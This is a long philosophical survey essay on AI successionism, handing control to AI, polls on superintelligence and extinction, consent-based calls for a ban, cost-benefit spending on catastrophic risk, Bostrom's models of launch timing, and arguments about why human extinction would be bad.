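Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has publicly defended AI succession. In a 2023 talk he urged people to embrace it and prepare for it. He has also asked, "Why shouldn't those who are the smartest become powerful?" In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession was inevitable. He argued that no single authority runs the world, so nobody can decide for humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

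Each step of Sutton's argument is plausible, but inevitability is a strong claim. No single authority runs the world, yet as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person since biologists cloned a sheep in 1996. AI is far more profitable than cloning, so it is harder to hold back. Even if Sutton is right about what will happen, he needs another argument to show that we should welcome it, because something inevitable, such as death, can still be unwelcome.

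He answers that we can choose to see the AIs as our offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. This works for someone whose wish is vague enough to fit either view. But someone who wants there to be children in the year 3000 won't get that just by calling the AIs offspring.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, would accept only a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He organized the symposium that Samuel attended, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and told the audience that they could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, though perhaps not the best one available. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool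 or slave. It is your successor*, summarizes Faggella's view as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once believed something similar but no longer does.

Musk's view may have changed since 2015. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has no further role. As Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace our species, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Musk didn't say what would happen to humans afterwards. They might live on comfortably, but it is strange to leave their fate out of a definition of success.

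### How many people hold the view

Nobody has a good count of the people who would accept AI replacing humanity. In 2025 David A. Price wrote a Wall Street Journal essay about technologists he called the "cheerful apocalyptics". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told him that few people think this way, but that they hold influential positions. Landymore's article about the essay has the headline *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, which overstates the article's own claim that some of them are "pretty okay" with humanity being subjugated, replaced or wiped out.

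Vox says successionism is "not a fringe view" and cites the attendance of people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the symposium. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since Samuel, who wrote the article, was there too, as was Brad Carson, a former congressman who told the room that he wanted AI to be a tool. Samuel also cites effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, whose founder Guillaume Verdon has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Garry Tan put the movement's abbreviation in his social media profile, and Sam Altman told Verdon online that "you cannot outaccelerate me". But Tan could simply like fast progress, and Altman sounds as if he was joking. The better evidence is that over drinks after the symposium, guests who thought they were among friends discussed the end of humanity quite calmly.

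Even those guests disagreed with one another. Some were transhumanists, who want technology to improve people and keep some version of humanity going. A biologist wanted to merge humans with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres complains that the label hides people like these. Torres writes that many in Silicon Valley reject replacement by unrelated AI but still want "posthumans" to take over from our biological species, provided they themselves are transformed into those posthumans.

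Torres is right that *Homo sapiens* could disappear in either future. But the two futures would satisfy different wishes, and a person who cares about descendants has good reason to treat them differently. It also matters a great deal whether people who don't want to be transformed could stay as they are.

Successionism is also different from wanting AI to govern. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give ultimate control of its future to an all-powerful AI. People would still exist under such an AI, so the outcome could be good on every row of the table. They would lose only self-government, which many might count as part of humanity continuing. Williams cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco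 for three weeks when she wrote *Handing over humanity* (2026), so the figure is best treated as an impression. One AI developer told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. He sounds resigned, and Faggella's symposium would presumably dismay him.

### If experience is what matters

The best argument for successionism starts from a view many people already hold, that torturing a dog is wrong because of what the dog feels and that its species matters little. If minds matter because of what they experience, then a machine with experiences as rich as ours would matter as much as we do, and a world full of machines with better experiences would be better than a world full of people. Preferring the people anyway looks like prejudice, which is why Page used the word "speciesist", modelled on "racist".

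Opponents of the argument have difficulty justifying their preference for humans. If they say that humans are valuable because they love, reason or make jokes, a machine might one day do more of all three. But they seem to have no reason for their preference if they refuse to name any such quality.

However, the argument shows only that AI minds could matter, which isn't enough to support successionism. Parents who have a second child think it matters as much as the first, but they don't conclude that it may replace its sister, even if it is cleverer and happier. To conclude that humans should make way for AI minds because those minds matter too, one has to think of minds as interchangeable containers for good experiences, so that losing one is fine as long as a better one takes its place.

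Even someone who thinks this way has little reason to want humans gone. Torres cites longtermist estimates that the Milky Way could support 10<sup>45</sup> digital people per century. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so if the AIs left people the sun and its planets, they would give up roughly one part in 100 billion of what they could have had. Removing humans would be worthwhile only if they were likely to stop the AIs from spreading. Even that would be a reason not to let humans control everything, which is a much weaker conclusion than that AIs should replace them.

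### Which side one is on

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that preferring humans is not like racism. People openly give "It's a human being" as a reason to pull a stranger out of a river, and it needs no further support, whereas racists usually feel they have to invent further reasons, such as that their victims are stupid. He also denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans do or do not matter, and thought we can only ask what matters from our own. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and some humans who find the aliens' reasoning convincing. He thought the only question left at that point would be which side you are on.

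Samuel makes a similar reply in Vox. Value is "always value to someone", she writes, "and we're valuable to us".

This seems right as a defence of loyalty. Nobody thinks a man needs a theory of value before he may save his own daughter from a fire. But people have also appealed to loyalty to defend some terrible causes, and a conscious AI would be valuable to itself just as we are to ourselves. The human prejudice can justify refusing to step aside, but not treating conscious machines as if they didn't matter.

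Another reply, which depends less on taking sides, draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of a bias towards valuable things that already exist. Cohen argued that one should not destroy such a thing just to replace it with something slightly better. Most people would object to demolishing a medieval church to build a more beautiful one. On this view, humanity is worth keeping because it exists and is valuable, whether or not something better could exist in its place. This fits Scheffler's remark about wanting valued things to persist, and it explains why people can refuse replacement without thinking that humans are superior to every possible mind.

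A large enough gain can outweigh Cohen's bias toward existing things of value. Faggella promises forms of value beyond anything we could dream of, a much larger gain than replacing a church with a slightly nicer one. Those who want to keep humanity might answer that they know its value from experience, while nobody has seen the successors Faggella describes.

### Successors that might feel nothing

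Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious. If they can't, replacing humans with them would leave a universe full of activity that matters to no one. A successionist who cares about experience should consider that as bad as an empty universe.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander takes the hope for worthy successors seriously in *Should the Future Be Human?* (2024), but lists ways it could fail. AIs might not be conscious, might not be separate individuals as people are, and might have no use for art, philosophy or curiosity, which people care about partly because of how humans evolved. He also doubts that humans and AI will merge by default, since people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops. His list is useful because it turns "worthy" into conditions that people could in principle check, although nobody yet knows how to check for consciousness.

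Uncertainty alone might not stop a successionist who relies on expected value. Torres reports an estimate of at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people in the universe as a whole, against Bostrom's conservative 10<sup>16</sup> human lives. If all these lives are equally good, the AI future has the higher expected value as long as the chance that the AIs are conscious exceeds

10<sup>16</sup> / 10<sup>58</sup> = 10<sup>−42</sup>.

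Hardly anyone would hand over the world on odds like that, and many would see the result as a reason to distrust the method.

But the same method favours waiting. Suppose that AIs built today have a 90% chance of being conscious, and that a thousand years of research would raise it to 95%. If the future lasts a billion years, the delay uses up about a millionth of it and raises the chance of consciousness by five percentage points. A successionist who sincerely wants consciousness to continue should therefore be in no hurry, which makes the alliance with people who want to build AI as fast as possible rather odd.

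Waiting would also leave time to ask people. The AI successors that Sutton and Faggella describe would replace everyone, including those who never agreed to it. A couple who would happily leave the world to machines can decide only for themselves not to have children.

### Why the view spreads

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, examines why people come to believe successionism, not whether it is true. It argues that thinking about AI progress and its dangers is painful, and that an ideology presenting replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable takes the pain away. It therefore predicts that such ideologies will appear and spread.

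The resigned developer whom Teslo met fits this explanation quite well. It would also explain why some people who build AI hold the view, since they would otherwise have to worry about what they are doing. But those people have also spent the most time thinking about digital minds, so the arguments might have persuaded them. The opposite belief, that humans are irreplaceable, is comforting too. Knowing why a belief is soothing is a good reason to check it again, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

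### What pollsters have asked about replacement

No representative survey appears to have asked the public directly whether AI replacing humanity would be acceptable. Vox says that most people are "definitely not okay with it", which is very likely true, but it gives no figure.

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), which accompanied the book *Life 3.0*, comes closest to addressing this question. In it, 14,866 people said which of twelve futures they would prefer. One future, "Descendants", presents succession in its most attractive form. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, AIs replace humans "but give us a graceful exit", and people come to feel about them as proud parents feel about a child who is smarter than they are. Anybody could take the survey, and the people who did were presumably already interested in AI, so their preferences are weak evidence of the public's. The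 description also assumes that humans will approve of their successors, which is most of what people disagree about, so respondents could only say whether they liked that scenario.

Polls that use the word "replace" are usually about work. In May 2026, Rainie and Anderson found in *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) that 64% of US adults agreed that "by replacing human beings in most tasks, AI will undermine our sense of purpose". The other 36% chose a statement that AI would free people to find greater purpose. Both statements describe a future in which people are still alive.

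A more relevant poll, by Blue Rose Research, asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies present as successes. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. Humanity survives in all these futures, so the results don't directly show what people think of AI replacing humanity. Most people who don't want AI to rule them probably don't want it to replace them either, but someone could object to living under AI and still be glad for it to succeed humanity.

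People's answers could also change if they believed the AI was conscious. In the same poll, 72% opposed legal rights for AI. When Anthis and Ladak (2024) asked about *sentient* AI in 2023, 38% supported legal rights for it. The surveys are three years apart and differ in other ways, but people may well be more willing to grant an AI rights when told it can feel. However, 69% also supported a ban on sentient AI.

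In 2023, one in five Americans believed that some AI systems were sentient. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) expect this belief to become common. They were asked to assume that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040. Their median estimate was that, ten years later, 60% of citizens in the countries concerned would believe that digital minds exist. Pollsters could then ask about AI successors without first explaining the idea.

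## The wish for survival as an argument in AI policy

People who argue about AI policy mostly agree that the public wants humanity to survive, but they draw different conclusions from this. Some say developers have no right to build dangerous AI without asking everyone first. Others say governments should spend far more on safety. Others say altruists can leave survival to everybody else and work on something different. Another argument is that people who want to go on living should accept a large risk of extinction, because the same technology might let them live for centuries.

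### Asking before taking the risk

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". A note above the statement lists several worries, from lost freedom to potential human extinction. The institute's page of open letters lists 134,015 signatures.

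Public buy-in is a separate condition from safety, and the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, defends it as a matter of consent. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Building superintelligence might kill everyone.
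2. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement.
3. People have not agreed, and because they want to live, nobody may assume that they would.
4. Developers therefore may not build it yet.

This argument depends very little on the wish for survival. It holds even if nobody cares about the year 3000, and it would apply equally to a machine that might kill only 80% of people. It also doesn't require people to have good reasons, since a patient may refuse an operation for a bad reason or for none.

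Agreement by eight billion people is hard to define. If everyone has to agree, one person can block a technology forever. If a majority is enough, it can expose the minority to a risk of death they refused, which is wrong according to the second premise. The statement doesn't specify how large a majority it requires, or whether Americans could agree on behalf of Nigerians.

The two conditions also overlap. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. If superintelligence were safe, the second premise would give nobody a veto, because there would be no serious risk to agree to. People might still object to living alongside it, but for reasons other than extinction.

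Delay also harms people who have not agreed to it, such as someone dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure. A defender of the ban can answer that withholding an untested drug from a patient is not as bad as injecting everyone in the hospital with it. That seems right as a point about rights, but it is little comfort to the patient, and it becomes harder to defend the longer the delay and the smaller the risk.

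### Who speaks for humanity

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a similar demand of the researchers who warn about extinction. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It combines longtermism, total utilitarianism and transhumanism, and they think few people hold all three views. When the philosopher Toby Ord writes that "we" could steer humanity to safety and then have time to think, they ask who "we" is. Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and rich donors fund much of the work.

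Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, but they object to what else researchers include under "existential risk". Under Bostrom's early definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years but never made another major technological advance. Wanting to prevent extinction does not commit someone to preventing that outcome. People may also disagree about which safety measures are worth their drawbacks. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept, and the threat of extinction is about the largest emergency they could invoke.

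Cremer and Kemp's evidence about the public is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, the broader group that includes utilitarians, and a 2007 survey of 760 transhumanists, 90% of whom were men. These figures show who holds the views, but not how many other people would accept them after hearing the arguments. Their conclusion is probably still right, and they acknowledge that a view can be unrepresentative and true.

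They want ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking. This would test consent better than a signature or a quick poll, because people would have time to learn what they were agreeing to. But the result might disappoint everyone who works on extinction, because a citizens' assembly that accurately represented the public could decide to spend the money on healthcare, which Americans rank well above preventing extinction.

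### What campaigners do with polls

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults just before it released the statement. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), states that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". The institute calls the public's preference for strong oversight "a clear mandate".

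Its president, Max Tegmark, presented the 5% as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because about 31% of the sample belonged to neither the 5% nor the 64%. Some of them may have been unsure or have wanted companies to go ahead at a moderate speed. Aguirre similarly generalised from a sample of 2,000 Americans when he said that the institute had asked humanity and that humanity found the developers' behaviour unacceptable.

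Survey respondents rated human extinction, people becoming feeble and dependent, and the concentration of power as the top reasons not to develop advanced AI. But the pollsters supplied these reasons, so we don't know how many respondents would have thought of extinction themselves.

In the full report, the Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that very few respondents believed superhuman AI would never be developed, and that half expected companies to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. This matters for the consent argument because people who think something is inevitable may stop objecting to it, and a government that judged consent by the absence of protest could mistake their resignation for agreement.

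Regulation also sounds better when a poll doesn't mention its drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) makes this point about earlier polling and says that pollsters have rarely measured the public's preferences against the trade-offs. Its own survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 was meant to fill that gap, but the respondents came from opt-in web panels, the kind that Roser left out of his comparison of AI polls.

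The careers charity 80,000 Hours made more modest use of a poll in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. YouGov had found that 46% of respondents were concerned about this risk, and the charity took the finding as a sign that it could worry less about sounding like science fiction. This is reasonable, since people who say they are concerned will probably at least listen. The charity also guessed that most people would agree that avoiding extinction should be a top priority, but Coleman and colleagues' surveys suggest that this depends on whether the question also lists other problems.

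### Paying not to die

A government could decide to spend more on preventing catastrophes without settling what people think about the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that people's ordinary interest in staying alive already justifies spending much more than governments do now.

They are wary of the longtermist argument because many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A loss that large would also justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk. A government that followed this reasoning might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would vote it out of office.

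Shulman and Thornley instead apply the method US agencies use to decide whether a safer road junction is worth building. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation puts at $14.2 million for 2025.

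The example below uses that figure along with Shulman and Thornley's other assumptions. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, so an average American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if one occurred. They propose measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and estimate that these would lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

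- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $14.2 million each, those lives are worth about $2.6 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth about $1.3 trillion today.

The measures are therefore worth over three times what they cost, even if the government ignores foreigners and future generations. Shulman and Thornley used a deliberately low value of $7 million per life and still estimated the benefits at $646 billion.

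The result depends on the estimate of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. At the current value of a life, the measures would break even if they prevented a catastrophe in one decade out of about 3,300. If the true figure were one in 10,000, their benefits would be worth about $130 billion, which is less than they cost. Nobody can determine by experiment which figure is right. But much military spending also depends on estimates that can't be tested this way, and it would be odd to demand better evidence only for pandemics and AI.

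The calculation gives no weight to humanity's survival as such. It counts only the deaths in a catastrophe, whether five billion people die and the rest rebuild or everybody dies. The infertility scenario shows this most clearly, because a programme to prevent universal infertility would save no lives by this method. The government would have to justify the programme by what people would pay to have children, to have younger people look after them, or to know that humanity will go on.

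Shulman and Thornley include that last wish through what they call altruistic willingness to pay. There are precedents for this. The US Department of Justice once counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. An appeals court rejected a measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on a wilderness existing, even if they never visit it. People's interest in a human future they won't live to see is rather similar.

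If Americans would pay an average of, say, $5 a year for humanity to continue, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things that do little for people alive now. The main example is refuges, where a small group could survive a disaster and later rebuild civilization. At that price, the wish for humanity to continue adds about 4% to the $400 billion programme, though the money could pay for refuges that would otherwise get nothing. For the wish to count as much as the lives saved in the example, each American would have to be willing to pay about $4,000. Coleman and colleagues asked about the world's money and not the participants' own, so we can't tell from their survey whether the true figure is closer to $5 or to $4,000.

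### Leaving survival to everybody else

Some altruists think that because the wish to survive is so common, they should work on something other than preventing extinction. In 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether the next available person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. One commenter in the *Discussion Thread* wrote that most people already have "a strong drive to perpetuate humanity", whereas effective altruists also care about the suffering of others and should therefore try to make sure the future isn't full of it. Another thought everybody has a reason to worry about extinction, but few people are working out how to reach a worthwhile future.

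Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives is worth 100 units. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 1 unit, while making that future 1% better adds 0.95 units. These gains are almost equal, so the choice depends mainly on which improvement is easier to get. Neglect matters here because the first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the thousandth.

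However, a problem is neglected if few people work on it, even if many want it solved. This can easily happen with public goods, such as safety from extinction. Shulman and Thornley put US spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019, and worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year. The AI figure relies partly on a 2020 estimate and is surely too low by now, but it shows how little money had gone toward a goal that nearly everyone shared.

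The argument would also undermine its own conclusion. Nearly everyone wants a future with less suffering, and a commenter in the thread pointed out that socialists, environmentalists and libertarians all think they are working towards a better one. If a common wish were reason enough to leave preventing extinction to others, the same would be true of improving the future.

One commenter in the thread disagreed that the wish is strong, having found that most people care about themselves, their children and perhaps their grandchildren, but have "very weak preferences" about humanity as a whole. The commenter still favoured work on the quality of the future, but because of a person-affecting view. Two people who disagreed about what the public wants therefore recommended the same thing, which suggests that neither argument depended much on the public's wishes.

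A widely shared wish for survival can even be a reason to work on preventing extinction. Another commenter expected extinction prevention to attract a far broader coalition than plans to make the future large and wonderful. An official who wants to fund pandemic detection, for example, doesn't have to persuade anyone that pandemics are bad. Several others doubted that anybody can steer the distant future, whereas extinction is one of the few outcomes certain to last.

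There are better reasons to work on the quality of the future. A person who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness, as some in the thread did, will think that preventing extinction does harm. Their reason is a prediction about the future, and it would be just as relevant if nobody else cared about survival.

### Risking extinction for longer lives

The cost-benefit argument counts the lives of people alive today, which AI might lengthen or end. Bostrom (2026) takes this point much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that everyone will also die if nobody builds superintelligence, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian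 roulette.

His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, and would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

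Bostrom then asks how long to wait, since launching now and never launching aren't the only options. Each year of delay makes the technology safer, but some people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then by his formula the best time to launch is after a little over nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would raise a person's chance of a long life by about two percentage points, but the chance of dying from ordinary causes during that year would lower it by about the same amount.

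People of different ages would prefer different launch dates. With the same formula and rate of research, someone who expects to live 60 more years should want to launch at a risk of about 13%, and someone who expects to live six more years at about 61%. Bostrom recognizes this conflict, and thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have less to lose. His comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient accepts the risk of an operation for herself, while an 85-year-old who voted for an early launch would also be accepting the risk for her great-grandchildren.

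He also tries more realistic versions, in which people care less about distant years, dislike gambling with their lives, or learn about the risk from safety tests. In most of these, the best course is to get to advanced AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, because researchers could make fast progress once they had the real system to study. He says that none of this is a policy recommendation, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing the work into secret military programmes.

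Bostrom deliberately adopts a person-affecting view and leaves the value of future generations for later work. But people alive now can want humanity to continue, and even a person-affecting view could include that wish if it covers what people want as well as how long they live. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have preferences about future generations, but he does not include them in his models.

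A toy model, which is not Bostrom's, shows how much difference such a wish could make. Say that a person has *L* years left, would gain *G* more if the launch went well, and values humanity's continuation as much as *C* years of their own life. Without the launch, they have *L* + *C*. With it, they have a 1 − *p* chance of *L* + *G* + *C* and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth taking if

*p* < *G* / (*L* + *G* + *C*).

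The table gives the highest acceptable risk for someone with 40 years left. In the first row, the person values each of the 960 extra years as much as an ordinary year. In the second, the person values all 960 together as much as 60 ordinary years.

| | *C* = 0 | *C* = 40 | *C* = 1,000 | *C* = 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *G* = 960 | 96% | 92% | 48% | 9.6% |
| *G* = 60 | 60% | 43% | 5% | 0.7% |

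A person whose *C* is 40 would be just willing to die today to prevent an otherwise certain extinction that would come after everyone now alive had lived out their lives. That is a strong wish, yet in the first row it lowers the acceptable risk only from 96% to 92%. For the acceptable risk to fall to 48%, the person would have to be willing to die today to make that extinction four percentage points less likely. For it to fall to 9.6%, they would have to be willing to die for a reduction of less than half a percentage point, and few people are that devoted to humanity.

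The second row is probably closer to how people think. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot. Anyone who valued every extra year equally would be indifferent to that bet and would take it for a small extra reward. He makes a moderate adjustment for this reluctance and finds that it lengthens the wait without changing the overall pattern. In the second row, which assumes a much stronger reluctance, even a modest wish for humanity to continue makes a real difference.

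The toy model assumes that humanity is safe without superintelligence, which biases it against a launch. Suppose instead that other causes, such as engineered pandemics, pose a 20% risk of extinction, and that a successful launch would remove it. The limit in the first row for someone with a *C* of 9,000 then rises from 9.6% to about 28%. A person who cared only about humanity's survival would accept any risk from AI below 20%, since the launch would then make extinction less likely overall.

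But such a person would usually do better to wait. The deaths that make delay so harmful in Bostrom's models do not end humanity, so someone with a very large *C* could accept a century of safety research as long as the other dangers stayed low.

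## Whether a shared wish shows that extinction would be bad

Policymakers can treat the wish for humanity to continue as one preference among many. Some people also take it as a sign that extinction really would be bad. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. People in many cultures recoil from the infertility scenario, although nobody in it dies early.
2. The best explanation is that they can see that the world would lose something valuable.
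3. Extinction is therefore bad, apart from any deaths it involves.

### From caring to value

The claim about many cultures goes beyond the evidence. The surveys of how bad people find extinction cover Americans, Britons and 143 people in China, and about a third of the Americans and Chinese did not call extinction within a century bad. Some people are openly indifferent, such as the economist Lester Thurow, whom Trisel (2004) quotes in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*. Replying to a speaker who had compared the earth's 4.5 billion years to a flight around the world, Thurow said he didn't care whether man stayed on the plane for another eight feet (about 270 years) or another three times around the earth. Trisel doubts that mail carriers and nurses care much about the distant future either, but he has no survey to show it.

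Even if everyone recoiled from human extinction, that would not prove they were right to. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1861 that the only evidence that something is desirable is "that people do actually desire it". G. E. Moore objected that "desirable" means "worth desiring", not "able to be desired" in the way that "visible" means "able to be seen", and that people desire plenty of things that aren't worth desiring. Mill's defenders reply that he offered desire as evidence, not as proof. How good the evidence is depends on what else could have produced the desire.

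The shared wish for humanity to survive could have come from love of humanity. Football supporters are distraught when their club folds, and their love of the club can explain this without supposing that they have noticed a value that everyone else missed. We can at least ask people who don't follow football about the club, but a survey about human extinction has no comparable outsiders, because everyone who answers it is human.

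A shared wish could show at most that extinction is bad in one respect, since extinction could involve a real loss and still be better than the alternative. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, points out that nearly everyone would choose extinction now over a million years of people whose lives are not worth living. He also argues that large enough benefits to people alive today could make up for the loss of future generations.

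### What the world would lose

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen explains why many philosophers look beyond the deaths involved for what would make extinction bad. Billions of people will die even if humanity continues, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference seems to be that others will survive them, so philosophers have to say why that matters.

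Torres uses a graph of a catastrophe's badness against the number of deaths to show how people disagree about this. Nearly everyone agrees that the line rises as more people die. When the last person dies, the line levels off on an equivalence view, jumps on a further-loss view, and falls on a pro-extinctionist view. How far it jumps depends on what someone thinks the world has lost.

Parfit thought much of the loss from extinction would be the happiness of everyone who would have lived later. Toby Ord, who studied under him, also cites future happiness, along with knowledge, beauty and justice. According to a 2021 review of his book *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books, Ord once took comfort in thinking that the destruction of humanity might not be bad, since people who never exist can't suffer. He now thinks that protecting humanity's future could be our most important duty.

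The reviewer objects that this duty would have no limit. Suppose that each century of civilization has a value of *V*, and that humanity has a one in six chance of going extinct in each century. Humanity would then last six centuries on average, worth 6*V*. Halving the risk permanently would raise this to 12*V*, and removing all human-made risks would raise it to 10,000*V*, so almost any sacrifice would seem worthwhile. But these gains assume that we can lower the risk for every century to come. Halving it only for this century would raise the expected value from 6*V* to 6.5*V*, which would justify a large but limited sacrifice.

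The amount of happiness a future would contain also doesn't fully match how much people seem to mind losing it. The philosopher Owen Clifton, in a paper that Queen's University summarizes, argues that losing a utopia would matter terribly and losing a dystopia would not, even if the dystopia contained more total happiness. For example, 100 billion people whose lives are barely good, at 1 unit of happiness each, have more total happiness than 10 billion people at 9 units each.

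*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) considers both the argument from happy lives and the view that humanity is valuable for its own sake. James Fanciullo explains that Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Someone who properly appreciates such a thing will be inclined to make sure it survives. This view fits people's preference for a small, long-lasting humanity over a large, short-lived one, because a million people at a time can keep humanity going as well as a billion can. It is also compatible with believing that there is no reason to create extra happy people.

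However, it would be circular to support Frick's view by pointing out that people treasure humanity. A person who doubts that humanity is valuable for its own sake already knows that people treasure it, and is asking whether they should. It is also unclear how much of humanity has to survive. A few hundred people on an island would keep the species going, but most people who want humanity to continue would hope for more than that.

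Some philosophers think that extinction would be bad because it would leave important work undone. Jonathan Bennett proposed this idea in the 1970s, and Jonathan Knutzen develops it in *Unfinished Business* (2023). Torres gives the example of a complete scientific theory of the universe, and quotes a 1971 article that lists world peace and universal prosperity. But people can finish such projects. If scientists had completed their theory by 2600 and the world was peaceful and rich, no unfinished business would remain as a reason for humanity to continue. Bennett presented his support for humanity's survival as a personal preference, so he was not trying to infer value from it.

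We might also owe it to the dead to avoid extinction. Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote about nuclear weapons, thought that if humanity went extinct, everyone who has ever lived would die a "second death", because nobody would remember them. According to Western University, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns is studying, among other questions, whether we have an obligation to our ancestors. But it is hard to say what our ancestors would be entitled to. A suffragette who went on hunger strike wanted later women to be able to vote. She didn't necessarily want there to always be later women, and she could hardly have obliged them to have children.

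### A pill that makes everyone happy and infertile

The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that gives everyone alive the best possible life but makes them all infertile. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, assigns values to the outcomes. If many people refuse the pill, everyone now alive has a life worth 8, and a great many future people have lives worth 10. If everyone takes it, everyone now alive has a life worth 10, and no future people exist.

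This case is a better test than ordinary infertility because the people alive are better off. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who considers human extinction the worst outcome that could realistically happen, thinks taking the pill would still make things worse, and concludes that this must be because of the people who would never exist. That does not seem to follow, since someone who accepts Frick's view could object to the pill for the sake of humanity rather than any possible person.

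Roberts agrees with McMahan that possible people matter for their own sakes and that a happy person benefits from existing. But she thinks he still has to show that someone's missing out on existence counts against an outcome. She suggests that a person's loss may count against an outcome only if that person exists at some time in that outcome. On this view, a miserable child's suffering counts against creating her because she would exist, but a happy child's loss doesn't count against failing to conceive her because she would never exist.

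McMahan replies that if a child's future misery is a reason not to create her, then a child's future happiness should be a reason to create her. Roberts's principle explains how the two cases could differ, but she doesn't claim to have proved it. Most parents seem to accept something like her principle, since couples who stop at two children rarely feel they have let down a third. But many of these parents would presumably be appalled if everyone took Glover's pill.

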